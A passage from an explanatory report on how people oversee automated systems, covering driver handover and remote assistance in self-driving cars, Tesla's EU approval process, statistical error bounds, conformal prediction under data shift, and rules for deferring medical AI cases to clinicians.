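The most important difference from Level 2 is that a Level 3 system must recognise every situation where it needs to hand back control. The driver no longer has to look for the car's mistakes, only respond to an alarm. This is much easier, but it means nobody is watching if the alarm fails to sound.

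Few carmakers have offered Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz offered one called Drive Pilot on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and BMW offered one on the 7 Series. Early in 2026, the press reported that both companies were leaving Level 3 out of the updated S-Class and 7 Series because few customers wanted to pay for it. That may leave no new Level 3 car on sale in Europe. China approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only for trials run by companies, not for sale to private drivers. Carmakers have put more effort into Level 2 systems that work on more kinds of road but leave the driver responsible the whole time.

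### Level 4: help from a distance

Driverless taxis have no driver to alert, so their operators employ people in remote centres. A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a data connection, and any delay in the video makes this dangerous at speed. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice while the car drives itself.

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, mainly uses assistants. The company explained in a 2024 blog post that a car can send an assistant a question it can't resolve, such as which lane a row of traffic cones has closed. The assistant looks at live camera views and answers the question or suggests a path. The car considers the response along with its own sensor data and remains in control throughout. Tesla, by contrast, has told a US senator that its staff can drive its robotaxis remotely at low speed as a last resort.

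In February 2026 Waymo told the same senator, Ed Markey, that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received help 2–4% of the time.

The ratio of cars to assistants matters because several cars may need help at once. Using Cruise's figures, if each of 20 cars needs help 3% of the time, one assistant is busy a bit under half the time, and two or more cars need help at once about 12% of the time. Sharing a pool of assistants between all the cars shortens the wait, but only if the cars run into trouble at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights at the same time, creating a backlog, and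 cars blocked streets while they waited.

A remote assistant is in much the same position as an eye specialist who sees only the patients that IDx-DR refers. The assistant can help when the car's software is uncertain and requests help, but the software sends no request when it is wrong with high confidence. An assistant also can't act in time to prevent a crash that is a second away, so the car has to avoid it without help.

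UNECE's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026. The regulation covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe

Tesla Assisted Driving steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and country roads as well as motorways. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) until autumn 2026. Despite the old name, it is a Level 2 system, and the driver is responsible for everything the car does.

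RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026. Drivers must keep their eyes on the road but can take their hands off the wheel if they stay ready to take it again. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, said this was the main difference from systems already on the market, since Europe had previously allowed hands-off driving only on motorways.

The system doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. According to European Commission guidelines, a maker applies to one country, which can give a provisional approval valid only there. Other countries may recognise it while they wait for an EU-wide decision. Lithuania was the first to recognise RDW's approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and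 Greece fast-tracking* (2026). About a dozen countries have now done so. Italy is the most populous, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

RDW argues that strictly monitoring drivers makes up for letting them take their hands off the wheel. An inattentive driver gets warnings and, if these don't work, is temporarily locked out of the system. RDW describes its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June. It spent more than 18 months on the assessment and carried out over 1,000 test runs on test tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it.

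In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC called for the evidence to be made public and asked whether the system makes driving safer than emergency braking and lane keeping do alone, since EU law already requires both. RDW's comparison could in principle answer this, because the Teslas without the system should have those features too. But RDW has not published the results, and says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. RDW has also weakened its claim, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in the later explanation.

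RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 cars drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands after the approval "without any relevant incidents". It doesn't define "relevant". The distance works out at about 600 kilometres per car, which is probably too short for many drivers to have become complacent. (What such distances can show about crash rates is covered later.)

ETSC's main worry is complacency. It asked how RDW had assessed over-reliance over weeks and months of use, and how the car would respond to a driver whose "available" hands were holding a phone. In a June letter to ministers, *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), ETSC accepted that driver monitoring can reduce inattention but said there was no evidence yet that monitoring eliminates the problem.

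The letter also cites two US investigations of Tesla's software, one into cars running red lights and the other into a failure to warn drivers when camera visibility is poor. RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. If so, the American faults may not occur in Europe, but Tesla's much longer record on American roads isn't evidence that the European version is safe.

Several regulators also had doubts. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes their emails. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" that Tesla let the system break speed limits. Jukka Juhola of Finland's Traficom asked whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit. Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving cars ahead of EU vote* (2026) reports that Finland nevertheless approved the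 system in November.

Tesla has made several changes to win over the others. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) lists attention warnings that come sooner and a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Drivers can now set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. This may be a response to Regulation 171, whose original version forbids a default setting above the limit. The new name also fits the regulation better, since UNECE wants carmakers to avoid terms that national authorities consider misleading.

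These changes may not be enough. Jakobi reported on 2 December that, according to a European Commission letter, everyone involved still thought technical changes were necessary before an EU-wide approval. Two days later, France's transport minister said France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France had been one of the system's most prominent critics, and it has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

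As of 5 December 2026, two EU committee meetings had passed without a vote, and the next was due on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Most of the countries that have recognised the Dutch approval are small, and Germany has not recognised it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected approval in December. If the committee votes no, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

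Even if it votes yes, it is unclear who will investigate when something goes wrong. The EU has no equivalent of the US agencies that investigate crashes involving these systems. At a meeting in July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse safety data from other countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC, RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities to discuss any situation that arose there.

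### The driver and the clinician

A driver often has only seconds to catch a mistake. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, and the driver has to notice the mistake, decide what to do and act before the car reaches the hazard. PRAIM's radiologists also often spent only seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, but a radiologist can take several minutes over a difficult one or refer it to a consensus conference.

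The driver also has no equivalent of the second radiologist in double reading, who can catch what the first one misses. The nearest equivalent in a Level 2 car is automatic emergency braking, which can prevent some crashes but may rely on the same cameras that missed the hazard. Driver monitoring checks only whether the driver seems to be watching, so it doesn't provide a second check of the road.

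Supervising a car is easier than supervising a radiology AI in one respect, because wrongly overruling the car usually does no harm. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI may send a healthy woman for a biopsy. Unnecessary interventions by the driver therefore count for very little in the first section's break-even calculation. The main danger with a Level 2 car is that the driver will catch too few of its mistakes, since correcting it too often is unlikely to do harm unless the driver swerves or brakes suddenly.

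## What does an error bound guarantee?

Makers state how often a system errs in three ways, which people often confuse. They can give an average error rate with a confidence interval, for example that the software misses 3% of cancers, with an interval of 1% to 9%. They can give a probability for a single case, such as a 30% chance that this mammogram shows cancer. Or they can guarantee a rate over many cases, for example that the software's list of possible diagnoses will include the right one for at least 90% of patients. All three are averages over some group, so none gives the chance of an error for a particular patient.

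### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

Suppose a maker tests its software on 100 mammograms that show cancer, and the software detects the cancer in 97. The observed sensitivity is 97%, but another 100 cancers would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 99%. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The maker can't claim from this test that its software misses at most 5% of cancers, because the interval includes miss rates of up to about 9%.

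Sensitivity is measured only on women who have cancer, so at the German rate of about 6 in 1,000, a maker would need to screen nearly 17,000 women to include 100 with cancer. With 1,000 cancers, 970 of them detected, the interval would narrow to about 96% to 98%.

A test with no errors at all also leaves some uncertainty. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

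(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 300 trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups but gives much weaker limits for them. If only 30 of the 300 patients were over 80, the error rate for that age group could be as high as 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless the researchers looked thoroughly.

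The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and medical images often aren't. A microscope slide may yield hundreds of pictures of cells, all with the same stain and from the same patient. *PathoSafe*, a study of software that identifies pathogens, tested what happens when a maker counts each cell as a separate case. The resulting guarantee held in only 20% of the ways the researchers divided the data. (How many miles a fleet must drive to bound its rate of fatal crashes is a question for a later section.)

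### Probabilities for single cases

Many programs give a probability with each answer. If these probabilities are calibrated, about 30% of patients with a stated risk of 30% have the disease. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* notes that deep-learning models are often overconfident and poorly calibrated.

To check calibration, researchers group cases by stated probability and compare each group's average probability with the share of its cases that had the disease. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two values, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

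For example, a model might estimate a 10% disease risk for 800 patients and a 70% risk for 200 others. If 80 people in the larger group and 100 in the smaller one have the disease, the true rates are 10% and 50%. The gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The error is small on average even though the model overstates the risk by 20 points for the patients whom doctors are most likely to treat.

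A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, since halving every probability leaves the order unchanged. Developers can often correct this by using held-out data to fit a curve that maps the model's scores to observed frequencies, but the correction may not carry over to other patients. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India. All five ranked the 61 test patients perfectly, and the best version of each had a calibration error of at most 2.2 points. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, the errors were 68 to 76 points.

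This was a deliberately harsh test. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data, and only 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, compared with 63% in the Indian data. The test shows how far calibration can fall but doesn't measure the typical drop.

Even a well-calibrated probability describes a group. A program that gave every woman in German screening a 0.6% risk of cancer would be almost perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whom to recall.

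### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities, even unreliable ones, into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained model and some cases not used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the steps.

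Suppose a hospital has a program that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. The hospital wants prediction sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and it has 500 photographs with confirmed diagnoses for calibration.

1. The hospital runs the program on each of the 500 photographs and calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct diagnosis. A photograph whose correct diagnosis got 95% scores 0.05, and one whose correct diagnosis got only 20% scores 0.80.
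2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold. Here *n* is the number of calibration cases, *α* is the error rate the hospital will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Since 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, the threshold is the 451st smallest score.
3. For each new photograph, the prediction set includes every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, that means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

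If the program gives a new photograph a 60% chance of showing a harmless mole, a 25% chance of showing melanoma and less than 10% for each other diagnosis, the set is "mole or melanoma".

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 500 others, the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The set contains the correct diagnosis whenever that score ranks in the lowest 451 places, which has a probability of 451/501, or 90.02%.

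The guarantee holds even for a poor program, but the sets then have to include so many diagnoses that they are useless. A set can also be useless when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, describe two ways for a tumour detector to reach 90% coverage. It could give a single correct answer in 80% of cases, a single wrong answer in 10%, and "tumour or no tumour" in the other 10%. Or it could answer "tumour or no tumour" in 90% of cases and give a single wrong answer in the rest, so that every definite answer was wrong. A hospital therefore can't take 90% coverage to mean that the program's single answers are 90% accurate, which matters if the hospital uses those answers to decide which cases a doctor should see.

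The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. If an unlucky sample makes the threshold too low, coverage stays below 90% for as long as the hospital uses that threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases, coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on driving data in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading, then drew a circle around the predicted position. With calibration samples of 1,000 cases, the standard method gave circles with an average radius of 24 metres. These contained the vehicle 90.1% of the time on average, but only 55% of the samples gave coverage of 90% or more. A stricter threshold reached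 90% with virtually every sample, but increased the radius to about 27 metres.

A circle of that size is wider than most city streets, so a car that had to stay out of it could hardly move. A better prediction model would shrink the circle. Conformal prediction alone can't, because it measures the model's errors without reducing them.

### Conformal risk control

Prediction sets suit questions with one right answer, but a program that outlines a growth on an image can be partly right. Its users may care much more about the diseased tissue it misses than the healthy tissue it wrongly includes. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to bound the average of other kinds of error, such as the share of diseased tissue that a program misses.

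They tested it on a program that marks polyps, growths in the gut that can turn into cancer. The program gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp and marks every pixel above a cut-off. A lower cut-off is more cautious, since it marks more pixels and misses less of the polyp. The method measures the average share missed, *R*, on *n* calibration images at each cut-off. It then chooses the least cautious cut-off for which

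(*nR* + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the target and *B* is the worst possible error on one image. Here *B* is 1, for missing the whole polyp. Adding *B* allows for the possibility that the next image goes as badly as it can. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average share missed on those images must be at most 9.91%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues randomly split their images into calibration and test groups 1,000 times. The program missed 9.87% of polyp tissue on average, just under the 10% target. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the program missed more than 10% in many of the splits.

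The guarantee requires that the error never increases as the program becomes more cautious. The amount of missed tissue meets this condition, but a weighted total of misses and false alarms, like the one used to judge reviewers in the first section, can increase because a more cautious program raises more false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when an error can increase in this way, its true average can exceed the target by almost any amount.

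False alarms need separate attention, because a program that marked the entire image would miss nothing and so meet any target for missed tissue. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) built the bound into the training of a program that marks polyps, instead of applying it afterwards. This kept missed tissue at the target and cut the false positive rate by 23–42% on average.

The guarantee also depends on which error the bound covers. Missing 10% of polyp tissue could mean missing the edge of every polyp, which a surgeon would probably notice, or missing one polyp in ten completely. To prevent the second outcome, a maker should bound the share of polyps missed completely.

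### Average coverage and subgroup coverage

A guarantee of 90% average coverage can be met with 95% coverage in the most common nine-tenths of cases and 45% in the rest, since 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If the rest are the sickest patients, the guarantee is met even though coverage is only 45% for the people who most need it.

This happens with real clinical data. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 records of patients' first day in intensive care, from 82 hospitals, to predict who would die in hospital. One model's prediction sets were meant to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. They did so for 89.5% overall, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Those who died were fewer than 11% of patients, so the sets could leave out death for most of them and still come close to the target.

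You et al. corrected this by calibrating separately for each outcome and level of predicted risk. The sets then contained the true outcome for 90.8% of the patients who died. But for 63.7% of all patients, the set now included both survival and death, which gave doctors no new information.

Mehrtens and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and below it for the other six, including melanoma.

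Calibrating each group separately fixes the average for that group if it has enough cases, but rare conditions often don't. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* measured coverage for one severe grade of eye disease on 84 images from one dataset. Coverage of 90% on 84 images has a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 96%. For smaller groups, such as older women with that grade, the figure would be almost meaningless. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that a guarantee for every individual patient is impossible without further assumptions.

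Coverage can also differ between hospitals. You et al. show that a method can appear accurate when researchers combine patients from many hospitals, because coverage that is too low in one hospital offsets coverage that is too high in another. The combined result may therefore not hold for a doctor's patients at a single hospital.

### When conditions change

The conformal guarantee assumes that a new patient's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This is true if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of seeing them. A new hospital, a different scanner, a change in the weather or a software update can break this assumption. Error rates and calibrated probabilities depend on a similar assumption, since a figure measured in one place applies elsewhere only if the cases are similar.

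Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from three hospitals. They then tested it on slides from two others, and coverage fell below the target. Coverage also fell when they used slides from the original hospitals but changed the proportion that contained tumours. A hospital could therefore lose its guarantee without changing its equipment if more of its patients had tumours.

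Long and colleagues calibrated their circles on vehicles driving straight ahead, then tested them on vehicles that were turning. Coverage dropped from the intended 90% to 66.9%. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference to the prediction errors, because they depended mainly on how vehicles moved. The researchers also tested an image classifier on everyday photographs. Digital noise, motion blur and simulated fog all lowered coverage to below 90%, and the heaviest noise lowered it to 50%.

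It is hard to tell in advance which changes in the data will matter. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a statistical test found a clear difference between two sets of lymphoma samples, but the method misclassified only 26 of the 789 new samples (3.3%), within the 5% it allowed. By contrast, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that models of business data whose coverage had mostly been close to 90% before the COVID-19 pandemic had coverage anywhere from 12% to 100% during it.

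A self-driving car can break the assumption by acting on the guarantee. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a car that plans its route around prediction sets for nearby vehicles. If the car keeps further away from those vehicles, their drivers may behave differently, so that the calibration data no longer describe their behaviour. The proposed solution is to drive, collect new data and recalibrate repeatedly until the sets stop changing.

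### Methods for shifting data

The simplest repair is to recalibrate with local cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did this for a program that classifies blood cells. After recalibration on 1,000 images from a new source, the program's prediction sets contained the right answer for 90.2% of another 1,000, against a target of 90%. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* reports a harder case, in which one model's coverage had fallen to 75.4% on retinal scans from another site. Recalibration restored coverage, but the share of scans with a single diagnosis fell from 94.8% to 20.7%, which shows that many of the earlier single diagnoses were not justified at the new site.

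Local recalibration needs experts to label local cases, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer labels or none. One method gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones. If people over 70 make up 10% of the calibration cases but 30% of patients at the new hospital, each calibration case from that group counts three times as much as before. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that this works if the weights are correct and only the mix of inputs has changed, meaning that the same image still carries the same chance of disease.

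The conditions an error bound depends on may not hold. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods on pancreatic cancer samples from a different group of patients, with a target coverage of 95%. The best method reached 85.3%, and weighting made no difference to the method it was meant to improve.

Long and colleagues instead enlarged their circles to allow for a shift of a given size. This brought average coverage for turning vehicles back to the target, but someone has to specify the size of the shift beforehand. If the real shift is bigger, the guarantee no longer applies.

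| Application | Repair | Coverage before | Coverage after | Effect on the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans from another site | Labels for 10% of the local scans | 75.4% | 95.4% | Average size rose from 1.04 to 1.91 diagnoses |
| Turning vehicles | Allowance for an assumed shift | 66.9% | 90.5% | Average radius rose from 20 to 30 metres |
| Pancreatic cancer subtypes | Weighting of similar cases | 84.7% | 84.7% | Almost none |

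Other methods are designed for several possible changes at once. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested three algorithms for populations whose mix of subgroups is unknown. All three kept their coverage in every test, while the standard method failed in some. The one designed for the worst possible mix produced sets with far more coverage than necessary. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrated on the model's own predictions for unlabelled cases. On standard image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger.

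A program can also adjust its threshold continually, enlarging its prediction sets when they leave out the correct answer too often. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, this restored average coverage after a severe change in the data, though the sets became much less informative. The method works best when the correct answer is known soon after the prediction. A car's prediction of another vehicle's position can be checked within six seconds, but a breast screening programme may not find out about a missed cancer for two years.

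A hospital can test a guarantee before relying on it by having experts diagnose a sample of its own patients. If the target is 90% and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 82 of 100 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 89%, so the guarantee probably doesn't hold there. If they contain it for 84, the interval reaches 91%, and the hospital needs a larger sample to tell whether the guarantee holds.

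## How does a system choose which cases to send to a person?

If a program can estimate its own chance of error, a hospital can let it decide the cases where that chance is low and send the rest to a doctor. Engineers call this deferral. It links the two safeguards by using the error estimate to choose cases for human review. Not every clinical program offers it. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in an interview for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*.

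### Chow's rule

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and in 1970 worked out the tradeoff between refusing to answer and making mistakes. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the modern version, in which a machine should decline to answer when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from declining.

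Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of 50 to each error and 1 to each review, and its reviewer errs in 2% of cases. If the AI's chance of error on a case is *p*, letting it decide has an expected loss of 50*p*. Sending the case to the reviewer has an expected loss of 2, made up of 1 for the review and 0.02 × 50 = 1 for the reviewer's own mistakes. The hospital should therefore send the case to the reviewer when 50*p* is more than 2, which means when the AI's chance of error exceeds 4%.

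A program that judges whether a scan shows cancer could clear scans with a cancer probability below 4%, flag those above 96% and send the rest to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability matters only near the cut-offs. For example, a scan at 97% is flagged just as one at 99.9% is.

The rule depends on the probabilities being roughly right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong. A program that estimates its chance of error at 2% when it is really 10% will keep cases it should send to a person.

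### How much to automate

A lower threshold leaves the AI with fewer cases and a lower error rate on them. Suppose the AI is tested on 1,000 cases and has a 0.5% chance of error on each of 600, 2% on each of another 200, 6% on each of another 100 and 27% on each of the last 100. The hospital sends the riskiest cases to a person first, at the same costs as before.

| Cases the AI handles alone | AI errors | AI error rate on those cases | Reviewer errors | Total cost |
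|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 0 | 2,000 |
| 900 | 13 | 1.4% | 2 | 850 |
| 800 | 7 | 0.9% | 4 | 750 |
| 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 8 | 950 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 | 2,000 |

The 4% threshold leaves 800 cases with the AI, which is the cheapest option. Deferring the 100 cases the AI is most likely to get wrong prevents 27 errors, but deferring the next 100 prevents only 6. Chow showed that this decline is general. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the slope of the trade-off between AI errors and deferrals equals the threshold at any point. At a threshold of 4%, deferring 100 more cases therefore prevents about four AI errors.

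A hospital may prefer to start from an error bound instead of from costs. Suppose it requires, with 95% confidence, that the AI err in at most 2% of the cases it handles alone. If the AI makes 13 errors in 900 cases, its observed error rate is 1.4%, but its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, which is too high to meet the requirement. If it handles only 800 cases and makes seven errors, the upper limit on its true rate is 1.6%, so the hospital should defer the other 200 cases to a person. The hospital should then test the threshold that gives this split on new cases, because a threshold chosen for its results on one sample will often do a little worse on the next.

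Like average coverage, such a bound can hide a group of risky cases. Even if a larger test proved that the true error rate across the 900 cases is 1.4%, 100 of them would still each have a 6% chance of error, three times the reviewer's.

### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer has the same error rate on every case. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, and a good rule should account for that. Madras and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017).

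Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of error on each of two scans, so letting it decide has an expected loss of 5 units per scan. If the reviewer errs on 2% of scans like the first, sending that scan for review has an expected loss of 2 units, and the AI should defer. If the reviewer errs on 15% of scans like the second, sending it has an expected loss of 8.5 units, and the AI should keep it. Deferral can also be better when the AI's chance of error is below the old 4% threshold. For a case with a 3% chance of AI error, the expected loss is 1.5 units if the AI decides, but only 1.05 if the case goes to a reviewer who gets 99.9% of such cases right.

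Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the diagnosis and the deferral rule together, using examples of an expert's decisions. Their method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and trains the program to minimise

−log *p*(correct diagnosis) − *m* log *p*(defer)

where *m* is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. The probabilities of all the answers, including "defer", add up to 1, so the program can raise one only by lowering another. It gains from putting probability on "defer" only in cases the expert gets right. With enough data, this leads to the rule that makes the fewest errors when reviews are free: defer if the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right.

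The theory of deferral is much more developed than the medical evidence. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) reports the first test of a common approach, which adds a deferral rule to an already trained classifier, on medical images labelled by real clinicians. This approach did worse than the paper's own method, which can also give the clinician the AI's advice on a deferred case.

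### CoDoC

Hospitals usually buy diagnostic software that they can't retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC needs a set of past cases, each with the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

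CoDoC uses these to estimate how often the software and the clinician are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. It smooths the estimates to keep a few unusual cases from distorting them, then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. The hospital chooses how much weight to give missed disease relative to false alarms.

The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. For each case, CoDoC either accepted the AI's result or sent the case to ordinary double reading. In one setting, it matched double reading's cancer detection and reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

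A second setting raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%, detecting about 14 more cancers. Specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%, which Dvijotham and colleagues counted as no worse because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. In a group this size, a one-point drop means about 250 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer detected. That may be a good trade, but calling the specificity "no worse" hides the added false alarms.

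On an American dataset with different software, CoDoC reduced recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000 and roughly halved the reading workload. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, but that figure appears to come from detecting 29 of only 30 cancers, so the true sensitivity could easily be below 90%.

For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues used five commercial programs and chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, half of them for testing. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone for three of the programs, with a person reading the X-rays of roughly one in every three or four patients. It gave no improvement for the two strongest programs.

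To find out why, the researchers gave the deferral rule an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves and letting it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then it barely improved on those two programs, so no rule based on their confidence scores could have helped much. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before it pays for reviewers.

All of these results are simulations using decisions that clinicians had already made.

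### Evidence since 2025

PRAIM, the German study described earlier, used a form of deferral in practice, although radiologists still read every mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier retrospective test in which this approach had a sensitivity of 89.8%, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and slightly better specificity.

Verboom and colleagues tested a stricter version on 41,469 Dutch mammograms, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Their AI gave a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of that probability's uncertainty. They used half of the data to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. Uncertainty was low enough for the AI to decide 38% of the examinations alone, and radiologists double-read the rest. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading,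 and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7.

The saving was smaller than CoDoC's, but the AI sent women home or recalled them only when its result was certain. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. About 19% of the recalled women would have been recalled without any radiologist seeing their scan, and Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to look at theirs.

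*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Scottish GEMINI study, which ran an AI alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women. The researchers then simulated several ways of using the AI to save work. In one, a second radiologist read a mammogram only if the first radiologist or the AI flagged the woman for recall. This would have cut human reads by 37% and found all 106 cancers that double reading found. Another design would have cut reads by 44% and missed one of those cancers. By the rule of three, missing none of 106 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

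GEMINI also tested a live use of the AI that added human review instead of removing it. When the AI recommended recalling a woman and the radiologists didn't, radiologists looked at her case again. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

### Confident errors

Deferral can't correct an error that the AI makes with high confidence, because the case never reaches a person. In the worked example, the AI still makes 7 errors in the 800 cases it keeps, however good the reviewer is.

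PRAIM helps show how many cancers a fully automated system would miss, because radiologists also read the mammograms that such a system would have handled alone. Eisemann and colleagues report that the radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, counting women screened with and without AI support. That is about one cancer per 5,800 of these mammograms, and 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. The true number of missed cancers is probably higher, since this count leaves out those that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

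In the test half of Verboom's data, the AI would have confidently missed one cancer found at screening. The woman was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ. The first radiologist had also judged her mammogram normal, and she was recalled only because the second radiologist disagreed.

A hospital can look for errors the AI was confident about by having people check a random sample of the cases the AI didn't send them. This works for common errors, but rare ones require a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that the AI misses a cancer in fewer than one in 5,800 cleared mammograms, radiologists would need to check about 17,400 of them and find no misses.

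### Harder cases and changing reviewers

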